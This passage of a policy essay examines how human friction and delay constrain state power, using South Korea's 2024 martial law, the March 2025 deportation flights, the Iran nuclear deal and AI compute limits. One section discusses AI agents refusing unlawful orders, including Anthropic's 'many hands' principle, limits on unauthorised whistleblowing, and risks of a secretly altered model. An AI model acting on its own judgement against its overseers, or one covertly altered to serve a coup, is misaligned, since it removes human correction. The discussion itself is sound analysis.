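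South Korean authorities have since treated these officers very differently. Colonel Kim was selected for promotion to brigadier general in January 2026, according to Financial News (2026). Kwak, who had sent his troops but also stopped them, received a nine-year prison sentence in September, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). The hardest case is that of Colonel Cho Seong-hyun, who is associated with the order "Do not cross Seogang Bridge", which kept troops away from the Assembly. Prosecutors have charged him with taking part in the insurrection and maintain that he did not refuse orders, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge*. They have evidence that he told the units waiting at the bridge to leave their firearms behind and take batons, according to Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces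 insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops*.

### What an obedient force would have shortened

The Assembly's review time, as the timing condition defines it, was 155 minutes, and soldiers were inside the building after 129 minutes. The Assembly could still complete its review in the last 26 minutes because lawmakers' aides and other civilians obstructed the soldiers and commanders did not force their way into the chamber.

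An automated air-traffic system that took orders from the defence ministry would have cleared the helicopters at once. If this had saved only the 12 minutes in the radio transcripts, and every later step had happened 12 minutes earlier, the soldiers would have entered at 00:24, 38 minutes before the vote. If they had arrived at 23:00 as ordered and still needed 48 minutes to get inside, they would have entered at 23:48, an hour before the session opened. But the unwillingness to clear the chamber probably mattered more than either delay. A force ready to drag people out might have removed 40 lawmakers in the 26 minutes the soldiers actually had.

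Automation would also have made preparation easier. Yoon's circle had kept the plan from most of the people who would carry it out, so they could not leak it. The pilots had little warning, and one crew forgot its flight log. A planner who trusted software not to leak the plan could have prepared every aircraft and route weeks earlier.

Machines would still have faced the same flight time, snow and crowd. They could have passed the crowd faster only by hurting people more readily. In one confrontation, Ahn Gwi-ryeong, an opposition spokesperson, grabbed a soldier's rifle and shouted "Aren't you ashamed?" The soldier raised the weapon and then backed away, according to ABC News' *6 hours of anger, bravery and defiance*.

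Software that can approve a flight or trace a phone is closer than robots that can clear a parliament, so AI is likely to replace officials like the colonel before it replaces soldiers. A future president who attempted what Yoon did might still need soldiers willing to clear the chamber, but could get them there before the lawmakers arrived.

### Obstruction, atrocities and plain slowness

Officials can also use their power to resist lawful authority. Weeks after Yoon's impeachment, his security service blocked investigators who had come to arrest him, and the investigators detained him only on their second attempt, on 15 January 2025. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that the court upheld a seven-year sentence against him in July 2026, partly for using those guards to resist arrest. In the United States, the governor of Arkansas used the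 state's National Guard in 1957 to keep nine Black students out of a high school that a federal court had ordered to admit them.

Less dramatic obstruction is more common. Voters may elect a government to change a policy and then find that its staff quietly stall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that reasonable people disagree about how much officials should be able to hold up a president. Open refusal is easier to review than stalling, because an official who refuses openly gives a reason that a court or minister can examine and overrule. Stalling hides the disagreement, so nobody can settle it. A democracy can protect the legal officers who objected to the server seizure without protecting clerks who stall by losing files.

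Human forces have also carried out atrocities. In 1980 South Korean soldiers enforcing martial law killed well over a hundred civilians in the city of Gwangju. *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon* (Won, 2025) lists earlier presidents who used martial law to consolidate their rule, and their soldiers generally obeyed. Insiders exposed the killings at My Lai, which other insiders had committed, but the public learned of them only some twenty months later. A machine would not panic or take revenge, and a well-designed one might have refused to fire in both places. The contrast between martial law in South Korea in 1980 and in 2024 suggests that human staffing alone does very little to guarantee resistance, which depends on what officers believe about the law and about who will judge them later.

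Slowness hinders good orders as well as bad ones. The aviation unit's failure to prepare delayed an attack on the legislature, but it would have equally delayed the unit's response to a North Korean attack, which commanders had told some troops to expect.

### AI systems that refuse unlawful orders

A system that refused unlawful orders and carried out lawful ones promptly would answer several of these objections. O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to design AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to obey a broad set of laws even when the person in charge tells them not to. They worry mainly about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their users and willing to break the law for them. Under their proposal, the law would impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them the rights of a person. They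 consider the proposal especially important for agents that do government work.

Anthropic adopted a related idea in the constitution it published in January 2026 and uses in training its Claude models. The company notes there that illegitimate seizures of power have historically needed many people to cooperate. It asks Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold the power to account, and whether those seeking it act openly. These tests go beyond legality, so they could still apply after a ruler had rewritten the law.

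The constitution replaces only part of what human officials do. It covers Anthropic's general-access models, but the company also trains some specialised models that do not fully fit it. For now, it in effect rules out Claude reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic does not yet trust Claude's judgement on this. A refusal that nobody hears about may achieve little if a government agency can switch to another model.

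Rozenshtein doubts that developers know how to teach a model what following the law means. Even if they did, a model would rarely receive the whole plan at once. A coup might reach an AI system as separate, ordinary requests to clear a flight, find a phone and unlock a gate. People face the same problem. A Seoul court acquitted a retired colonel and a police official because the evidence did not show that they had understood and accepted the purpose of the martial law plan, according to Just Security. Colonel Kim did not need to know the purpose to refuse, because the crews' failure to explain it was reason enough. Developers could make software refuse unexplained requests too, but a commander could then type in a false purpose. A foreign enemy might also learn to trigger refusals, for example by making a military target look like a hospital.

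A further weakness is that a ministry using a single model throughout would get the same judgement everywhere. Yoon's orders had to pass through many people. Some obeyed while others stalled or objected, and the plan failed even though most did not openly refuse. If a single model refused, the plan would stop at once, but if the model was mistaken, or someone had secretly altered it, no dissenting officer would be left to obstruct the plan. Using models from several developers would help, provided they did not share the same blind spots.

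### Who decides what is unlawful

On the night of 3 December, senior officers at Seoul police headquarters argued over whether to obey the martial law decree, which banned political activity. A deputy chief who had passed the bar exam advised that the decree had legal effect in an emergency. The Seoul police commissioner then ordered officers to follow it, according to testimony reported in The Asia Business Daily's *On Martial Law Day, Police Blocked National Assembly*. Four months later, the Constitutional Court ruled the decree unconstitutional.

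An AI system instructed to obey all valid law could have made the deputy chief's mistake. Yoon had declared martial law without proper cabinet deliberation or the required signatures, and few people outside the room knew that at the time. So someone would have to tell the system whose view of the law to accept.

The executive's lawyers can quickly judge whether a plan is legal, but a president can appoint lawyers who will approve it. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives the US executive branch its legal opinions, needs reform for this reason. If the developer decides instead, a private company gains a veto over an elected government. Courts have the authority to decide, and developers could build AI systems that automatically comply with court orders, but a judge may not rule in time.

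A legislature could instead write a short list of prohibitions in advance, for the cases where the law is clearest. South Korea's constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, and its Martial Law Act forbids the arrest of lawmakers during martial law unless they are caught committing a crime. A system given only these two rules could have refused to help block the Assembly or drag its members out, without first deciding whether the declaration of martial law was valid. The list would miss abuses its drafters had not foreseen. A government planning a coup would also try to delete the rules beforehand, so a body outside the executive would need to be able to check at any moment which version of the software was running.

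## How long courts and legislatures need to review state action

South Korea's National Assembly could end martial law in under three hours because the constitution let one chamber do it with one vote. Most courts and legislatures need much longer to stop a government. Some of that delay comes from unwanted backlogs, but the drafters of constitutions intended some of it because they thought power did less harm if several bodies had to handle it in turn.

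### Why constitutions make power slow

The best-known defence of this idea is in *The Federalist*, the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the US Constitution. In *Federalist No. 51*, Madison wants each branch to have the means and the motive to resist the others. He hardly mentions time there, but it becomes important in the essays on the Senate. *Federalist No. 62* (1788) warns that large single assemblies give way to sudden passions, and recommends a second chamber whose agreement every bill would need. In *Federalist No. 63*, Madison adds that a senate can hold back a measure the public demands in anger "until reason, justice and truth, can regain their authority over the public mind". He thought such a body might have spared the Athenians the shame of sentencing a citizen to death one day and voting him a statue the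 next.

These passages are about making laws. Madison wanted to slow the legislature, which he considered the strongest branch, and he did not ask the Senate to slow the army or the police. Justice Brandeis applied the idea to the executive in *Myers v. United States* (1926). President Woodrow Wilson had dismissed a postmaster without the Senate consent that a statute required, and the Supreme Court sided with the president. In his dissent, which includes his remark about friction among the branches, Brandeis wrote that the framers separated the powers "not to promote efficiency but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". Supporters of capability friction can quote him, but his view lost, and the case was about who may dismiss an official, not how fast the government may act.

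A similar view won a majority in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Congress had let the attorney general suspend a deportation, and let either chamber cancel the suspension on its own. The House cancelled Jagdish Chadha's suspension. The Supreme Court struck down the chambers' power to do this because Congress can change a person's legal rights only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that convenience and efficiency are not the main objectives of democratic government.

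Friction can also slow the reviewers it is meant to help, as *Chadha* shows. Before that ruling, Congress could end a presidential emergency without the president's signature. It now needs either that signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a vote like the South Korean Assembly's would not bind an American president. In 2019, President Trump vetoed a resolution to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

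The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks Montesquieu and Madison asserted the value of separated powers without really arguing for it. In *Separation of Powers in Thought and Practice* (2013), he offers an argument based on the ten steps he counts between a policy idea and its enforcement against a particular person. Among other things, representatives debate and vote on a general rule, people get time to adjust their lives to it, and a court hears any dispute. His example is Voltaire, whom a nobleman's servants once beat. Even if Voltaire had deserved a beating, Waldron would want a statute long beforehand, then a hearing, then a formal decision on how and when to carry out the sentence. He would want these steps even if the ruler had won a free election by promising such beatings.

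Waldron says the aim is to channel power rather than restrict it. Each stage gives the person affected another chance to object, and each body does work that the others do not. Software that detects an offence, selects the offender and imposes a fine in one operation therefore removes several safeguards, even if it never makes a mistake.

Delay also gives people notice of a plan while they can still object. Officials who must defend the plan have to state their reasons, which may turn out to be false or unlawful. Opponents need days or weeks to find one another and hire a lawyer. Tempers also cool, although this can also help the government, because the public may lose interest as it calms down.

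### The case for a fast executive

Hamilton (1788) argues in *The Federalist 70* that a feeble executive makes for bad government, whatever the theory behind it. One person can act with more decision, secrecy and speed than a group, which matters most in war. Hamilton also argues that if a president needs a council's agreement, each can blame the other for a bad decision, and voters cannot tell whom to punish. New York's governor and council had blamed each other for some scandalous appointments. The same objection applies to permission rules, since a president who had to ask Congress before deploying a surveillance system could later say that Congress had approved it.

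Hamilton agrees with Madison about legislatures, writing that in them "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". On this view, a government should make its rules slowly and carry them out quickly.

The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that legislatures and courts no longer restrain the president much in practice. They say crises move too fast and the executive has too much information that outsiders lack, so Congress and the courts mostly approve what the president has already begun. Their main examples are the responses to the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. But they don't expect tyranny, because they think politics still restrains presidents. A president needs public support and a reputation for good faith, and may give up some freedom to keep them, for instance by appointing members of the other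 party.

Posner and Vermeule describe emergencies well, but the political restraint they rely on also takes time. Voters have to find out what the government did and then wait for an election, and a president in a final term will not face another. If cheap surveillance makes opponents more cautious, as Tokson fears, it weakens that restraint.

Lasting decisions, such as whether police may search every camera in a city, should be made slowly, as Madison and Waldron argue, because they rarely need an answer within the hour. But Hamilton is right that somebody must be able to respond at once to an attack. A legislature can meet both needs by deciding slowly which systems an agency may have, then letting the agency use the approved ones quickly.

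### How long review takes

A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours to keep a situation as it is. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once by the same amount. A preliminary injunction requires fuller evidence and can last until the case ends. Before making most regulations, an agency must publish a draft and consider the public's comments, a process called notice-and-comment rulemaking.

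The times below are a mix of legal limits, averages and single cases, so they are only a rough guide. Several come from a lawsuit over deportation flights in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025) records when the judge issued restraining orders. A dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. J. G. G.* (2025) gives the injunction hearing date, and SCOTUSblog's *Trump v. J.G.G* (2025) lists the dates of the emergency appeal. The four-year average for regulations comes from a 2009 study of 16 rules by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

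| Form of review | Time needed | Basis | When it meets the timing condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary restraining order | About 8.5 hours | Two orders on 15 March 2025 (District Court) | The judge hears of the action most of a day before it becomes hard to undo |
| Preliminary injunction | 3 to 4 weeks | Hearing set for day 24 (Supreme Court); 28-day limit on restraining orders | A restraining order holds the action still in the meantime |
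| Notice-and-comment rulemaking | 3 months to several years | Usual 60 days for comments, then 30 before the rule takes effect; four-year average (Government Accountability Office) | The law makes the agency finish the process before it acts |
| Ordinary legislation | 2 weeks to 2 years | Bank rescue of 2008; limits on phone surveillance in 2015 | The action continues for months, or its effects are reversible |
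| Appeal | 10 days to 10 months | Emergency ruling of April 2025 (SCOTUSblog); rough median for federal appeals | A lower court's order stays in force, or the effects are reversible |

Courts can use a quick form of review to make time for a slower one. A restraining order issued in eight hours can give the judge four weeks to consider an injunction, which can then preserve the status quo through a ten-month appeal. Judges can therefore slow state action themselves, but only if they hear about it before it is over.

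Congress has no equivalent of a restraining order to halt a programme while reviewing it. In June 2013 newspapers revealed that the National Security Agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk. Collection continued while Congress took nearly two years to end the practice and a federal appeals court took almost as long to rule that no statute had authorised it. The agency had already been collecting records secretly for years, when the public had no chance to review the programme. Congress could still prevent future collection because the programme was continuous, but it could not restore the privacy of calls already made.

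Rulemaking is the most thorough of these processes, but it often does not apply to the agencies that matter most here. The Administrative Procedure Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions from its rulemaking requirements and lets agencies skip the comment period for good cause. An agency can also usually buy and use software without making a rule.

### The deportation flights of 15 March 2025

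On 14 March 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation applying the Alien Enemies Act to alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, but did not publish it. The 1798 law lets a president deport citizens of a hostile country during a war or invasion. Officials had already moved many Venezuelan detainees to a facility near Harlingen, Texas.

The lawsuit went to James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal trial court in Washington. His opinion gives the following times, some based on flight-tracking data because the government would not provide details.

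| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | Five detainees sue to stop their removal |
| About 8:00 a.m. | Boasberg learns that he has the case |
| 9:40 a.m. | He bars the removal of the five, and officials take several of them off planes |
| 10:15 a.m. | Their lawyers ask him to protect everyone in the same position; the government wants to wait until Monday |
| After 11:00 a.m. | He sets a hearing for 5:00 p.m. |
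| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5:22 p.m. | He pauses the hearing so that the government's lawyer can find out about any flights |
| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes leave Harlingen |
| About 6:45 p.m. | He bars removals under the proclamation and says that anyone in the air must come back |
| 7:25 p.m. | He issues a written order |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The planes land in Honduras, where they stay for several hours |
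| After midnight | They land in El Salvador, and most of the passengers go to a high-security prison |

Boasberg issued the order that covered everyone ten and three-quarter hours after learning of the case. If the action became hard to undo when the planes left, his order came 80 minutes too late for one plane and an hour too late for the other. An earlier hearing might have stopped them, but Boasberg concluded that the government was apparently trying to move faster than the court. If so, officials might have responded to an earlier hearing by sending the planes earlier.

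The passengers were still in American custody when Boasberg gave his oral order, and they stayed there for more than five hours. The government could have returned them, as it did eight women and a Nicaraguan man whom El Salvador would not accept. The court therefore acted in time to stop the handover, and the government went ahead anyway. Speed and secrecy got the planes off the ground before the order, but they do not explain why officials handed the men over after it.

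The government argues that it complied because the men had been "removed" once they left US airspace, and because the written order, which did not mention bringing anyone back, replaced the spoken one. Just Security's *The Continuing Saga of Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry* calls this reading implausible because the written order began by referring to what the judge had said at the hearing. It also reports that the Justice Department's trial lawyers told agencies that evening to keep the men on the planes to avoid contempt of court. More senior department officials advised that the handover was lawful. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, stated in a declaration that she had relied on senior officials' advice when she let the transfer continue.

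The Supreme Court cancelled Boasberg's restraining orders on 7 April 2025 by five votes to four, because the detainees should have sued in Texas, where the government was holding them. All nine justices agreed that such detainees must get notice and a chance to challenge their removal. Boasberg continued to investigate whether the government had disobeyed his orders, because parties must obey a court order until a court overturns it. On 16 April he found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt, but said it could avoid prosecution by regaining custody of the men.

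An appeals panel threw out that finding. In November 2025 the full appeals court voted eight to three against reviving it, but left Boasberg free to resume his inquiry (Bloomberg Government, *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight*, 2025). Another divided panel ordered him to stop in April 2026, finding his order too unclear to support a criminal charge. The full court set that ruling aside in June (Eakin, *Full DC Circ. To Rehear Halt Of Alien Enemies Contempt Probe*, 2026). It heard three hours of argument on 29 September, and the judges often seemed deeply sceptical of the government's case (Associated Press, *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*, 2026). It had apparently not ruled by early December, more than twenty months after the flights.

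The men spent four months in the Salvadoran prison before a prisoner exchange sent them to Venezuela. As of June 2026, Just Security knew of none who had received a chance to dispute the claim that they belonged to the gang.

A month after the flights, another group of Venezuelans detained in Texas won a court order in time to stop their removal. They asked a judge for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on 18 April 2025, and appealed when the judge had not ruled 14 hours and 28 minutes later. The government reserved the right to remove them from midnight, and the Supreme Court forbade it at 11:52 p.m. In *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025), the majority treated the judge's failure to rule as a refusal and held that roughly 24 hours' notice was too short. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that the judge had reasonably waited for the government's reply and had seen only "sketchy evidence" that other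 detainees were in immediate danger. The risk of such fast review is that a court acting within hours may hear only one side.

### What a court can do afterwards

Nothing in Boasberg's account of the March flights depends on AI, but O'Keefe and colleagues expect AI to make such cases more common. They argue that an agency using AI could decide and act so quickly and on such a scale that courts would have no time to issue an injunction. An injunction governs only future conduct, so people already harmed would have to seek a different remedy, usually damages. Damages are harder to obtain, especially from the federal government, which people can sue for them only where Congress has consented. Contempt would rarely help, because officials would not have violated a court order.

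The problem gets worse when a state action affects many people. Boasberg's morning order protected only the five people who had sued, and officials went on preparing to deport the others. If software revoked the immigration status of 50,000 people overnight, each of them might have to discover the revocation, find a lawyer and file in the right court. *A. A. R. P.* helps by letting judges temporarily protect a whole group before deciding whether its members can sue together.

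The argument is weaker for physical actions because AI does not make aircraft fly faster, and the March journey took more than six hours with the stop in Honduras. But AI could shorten the preparation. Officials had been questioning and moving detainees for about two weeks, and lawyers had heard about the plan and sued before the buses left. If software had chosen the detainees and completed the paperwork in an afternoon, the lawyers might have learned of the plan only after take-off.

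An action inside a computer system can take seconds but is often easier to reverse. In the spring of 2025, US officials terminated the immigration records of thousands of foreign students after a bulk database search. Students sued across the country, many judges ruled for them, and the government restored the records within weeks. A court can also order an agency to resume a benefit, return a licence or release a bank account, though the person may have lost a home or left the country in the meantime.

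Courts can undo less of the harm from other actions. A judge can free a prisoner but can't give back the months spent in prison. If a judge orders an agency to delete data, officials will still remember what they learned, and other agencies may have copies. Courts can't bring back someone a drone has killed, make an informant's name secret again after it is published, or let people attend a protest that police prevented.

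Whether a deportation is reversible depends partly on the government's willingness to reverse it. In the spring of 2025 the government told a court that it could not bring back Kilmar Abrego Garcia, whom it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. It brought him back in June to face criminal charges. Temporary rulings can also have lasting effects. In September 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the Trump administration, for now, to continue rapidly deporting migrants to countries other than their own, according to News From The States' *US Supreme Court allows Trump to resume deportations outside immigrants’ home countries* (2026). By the time the courts make a final decision, it may be too late to bring some of those migrants back.

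A compulsory wait is most useful for actions that are fast and hard to reverse, such as disclosing private data or handing a prisoner to another country. For a cancelled benefit or licence, a legislature could instead require the agency to keep the old record and restore it automatically if a court rules against the cancellation.

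## What arms control shows about buying time to respond

Arms-control negotiators limit the equipment and material a state may hold. They try to ensure that building a forbidden weapon would take long enough for other governments to stop it. They also write delays into inspection procedures so that a state accused of cheating can protect its secrets before inspectors enter a site. A guilty state may use the same delay to hide evidence.

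### How the Iran deal lengthened the path to a bomb

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Centrifuges enrich uranium, meaning they raise that share, by spinning it as a gas. Most power stations use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. Iran's breakout time was the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. JINSA (2022), a Washington think tank that opposed the eventual nuclear deal with Iran, says breakout time depends on the size of the uranium stockpile, its enrichment level, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges.

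Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States and five other powers in July 2015. American negotiators had instructions to secure a breakout time of one year for at least a decade, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020). They could trade one limit against another, such as letting Iran keep more uranium if it ran fewer centrifuges. The final text limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of the oldest type for ten years. For fifteen years, Iran could also stockpile no more than 300 kilograms of uranium, enriched to at most 3.67 percent.

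The Arms Control Association's *Understanding the JCPOA* puts Iran's breakout time at two to three months before the deal and twelve months under it. A rough calculation gives similar figures. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and one of Iran's old centrifuges did about 0.9 units a year. Making enough uranium for a bomb takes about 5,400 units starting from natural uranium, but only about 1,500 if the state already has plenty of 3.67 percent uranium, because most of the work is in the early stages.

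| | Before the deal | Under the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 10,200 | 5,060 |
| Work they could do in a year | 9,200 units | 4,600 units |
| Stock of 3.67 percent uranium | 7,154 kg | 300 kg |
| Work needed for one bomb | 1,500 units | 4,400 units |
| Time needed | About 2 months | About 11.5 months |

The permitted 300 kilograms would have supplied only a quarter of what a bomb required, so Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium. The stockpile limit roughly tripled the enrichment work, and the centrifuge limit halved the speed of enrichment. The calculation leaves out some 9,000 centrifuges that Iran had installed but was not using, and 196 kilograms of uranium enriched to nearly 20 percent, which the Washington Institute lists among Iran's stocks before the deal.

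Breakout time includes only the time needed to produce the uranium. A state would still have to turn it into metal and build a working device. The estimate also assumes that the state uses all its known plants, where inspectors would probably notice the activity. Defense One adds that a state relying only on secret sites would take much longer.

The limits were also due to expire. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016), which had seen Iran's confidential enrichment plan, calculated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year.

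### Timely detection

A longer breakout time helps other governments only if they learn of the attempt early enough. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, plans its inspections around this problem. Its safeguards glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material with which a state might be able to make one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA also estimates how long a state would need to turn different materials into finished metal parts for a bomb:

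- 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal
- 1 to 3 weeks for pure compounds of either
- 1 to 3 months for either in used reactor fuel
- 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium

These estimates assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. The time allowed to detect a theft of material should roughly match the conversion time, according to IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, so inspectors must check bomb-ready metal far more often than power-station fuel.

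The time left for a response is the breakout time minus the time it takes to detect the attempt. Suppose inspectors visit once a month and a state starts producing uranium for a bomb the day after they leave. If breakout takes twelve months, other governments still have eleven months to respond after the next visit, but if it takes two weeks, the state will have enough uranium before inspectors return. JINSA suggests that a breakout time under two months could be too short for the United States and its partners to detect the attempt and respond effectively. The Iran deal therefore paired its limits with close monitoring, including electronic seals and, on request, daily access for inspectors to the main enrichment site at Natanz.

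### When inspectors have to wait

Daily access did not extend to sites Iran had not declared as nuclear. If the IAEA suspected secret work at such a site, it had to explain its concern and request access. Iran and the agency then had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission of the deal's eight parties had seven days to decide, by five votes, what Iran must do. Iran then had three days to comply. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* points out that Iran, China and Russia together could not block access without a Western vote.

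The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* contrasts this 24-day process with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that an earlier outline of the deal had seemed to promise. NIAC, an Iranian-American group that supported the deal, replied that no other international agreement gave the IAEA a similar power to force its way into a suspicious site. The 24 days could also begin late. INSS, an Israeli research institute, notes that only the IAEA could start the process, so a government with intelligence about a secret site first had to persuade the agency to act.

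The treaty banning chemical weapons has a faster procedure. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article lets the treaty's executive council stop an inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. They must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote, and preparations continue while the council deliberates. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets these deadlines:

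| Hours after inspectors reach the country | What the accused state must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 hours before arrival | Received notice of the site (at the latest) |
| 12 | Started recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 | Accepted the requested boundary or proposed a wider one |
| 36 | Brought the inspectors to the boundary, where they watch the exits |
| 108 | Let the inspectors in |

Once inspectors are inside, "managed access" lets the state protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can cover equipment, log off computers or limit sample tests to checking for listed chemicals. It must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. It may also take account of its constitution's limits on searches, which in the United States could mean getting a warrant to search a private factory. But it may not use those limits to conceal a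 violation.

A delay like this does little harm if the evidence outlasts it or somebody guards the site in the meantime. In 2003 Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at a Tehran workshop for months and renovated the building, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. At another Tehran site, Lavizan-Shian, Iran demolished the buildings and removed soil before inspectors arrived in 2004. The inspectors found no nuclear material, but this proved little because of the demolition. Computer files are even easier to destroy, and a 24-day wait gives a cheater ample time to wipe them.

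The chemical treaty reduces this risk by requiring a record of what leaves the site, which the Iran deal's access rules did not require. But the accused state can have about 24 hours after receiving notice before it must start recording traffic, and staff can leave in their own cars without a search.

The two procedures also differ in what happens if governments cannot agree. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it, whereas inspectors could enter a disputed Iranian site only if a majority of the commission voted in favour.

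No government has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, according to the *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) from the OPCW, the treaty's inspectorate. The OPCW has instead investigated chemical weapons in Syria and elsewhere under improvised arrangements. The threat of a challenge inspection may have deterred some cheating, but there is no record of how the deadlines work in practice. Most of the deadlines start at the point of entry where inspectors arrive, and as of May 2025, 51 member states had not named theirs.

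### What the time bought

President Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. Iran stayed within them for another year. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) predicted that a growing stockpile of low-enriched uranium would, by itself, shorten breakout time gradually, and that enriching to higher levels would shorten it faster. By December 2020, breakout time had fallen to three or four months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021).

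In 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent, which takes about 99 percent of the work needed for weapons-grade material. The 5,060 old centrifuges that the deal had allowed could in theory have turned that 60 percent material into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about five days. In July 2024 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, estimated Iran's breakout time at one or two weeks.

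On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined. In 12 days the two countries destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of its most highly enriched uranium when the strikes began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). That uranium was enriched to 60 percent and contains about ten significant quantities.

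The agency has been unable to check what happened to it. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports further strikes on nuclear facilities in a war that began on 28 February 2026. A draft US-Iranian memorandum in June called for Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, a senior Iranian official ruled out sending it abroad.

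In mid-November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

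The deal lengthened breakout time to about a year and kept it there from January 2016 until mid-2019. Iran did not rush to build a bomb in that period, so nobody had to use the extra months to stop it. The deal's ten-year limits also gave governments time to negotiate a successor, but the United States left after little more than two years without one. Six years passed between Iran's first breaches and the bombing. Inspectors reported the growing stockpile throughout, and governments negotiated over restoring the deal but could not agree on terms.

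Supporters of the deal blame the American withdrawal, while critics reply that the limits would have expired anyway. The limits worked while Iran observed them, but the deal did not last long enough to show what would have happened after they expired. The bombing removed much of Iran's known capacity to enrich uranium. It also ended the inspections that let outsiders calculate breakout time, so they can no longer do so with confidence.

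The old limits would also buy less time today, because Iran has developed much faster centrifuges. The blogger strategicsimplicity, in *Coming Up Short*, calculates a breakout time of only six or seven months even if Iran gave up every centrifuge and all its enriched uranium. This is one person's estimate and assumes Iran has replacement centrifuges on hand.

### Countable chips and copied models

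Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, which they would need if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett considers a plan resembling nuclear arms control, in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and let rival states verify that they had done so. The United States and the Soviet Union deeply distrusted each other but accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties. Barnett takes this as evidence that rivals could agree to something similar for AI.

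Inspectors could count some of the hardware AI needs. A handful of factories make nearly all of the most advanced chips, and relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A finished model is much harder to track, because it can run on a few chips and anyone with access can copy it. The trained parameters of the best open-weight models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers also routinely make many copies during training. A state can show inspectors that it has diluted a batch of uranium, but Barnett calls proof that every copy of a model is gone "an unsolved problem".

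Limits on computation may also lose their effect faster than limits on centrifuges. The Iran deal's limits could be expected to work for ten years because they restricted Iran to an old centrifuge whose output hardly changed. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a model takes 10,000 chips today, training an equally capable model in two years would take about 1,100 chips at the slowest of these rates and about three at the fastest. Governments would have to keep lowering the amount of computation they permit, and Barnett expects them to restrict some AI research as well.

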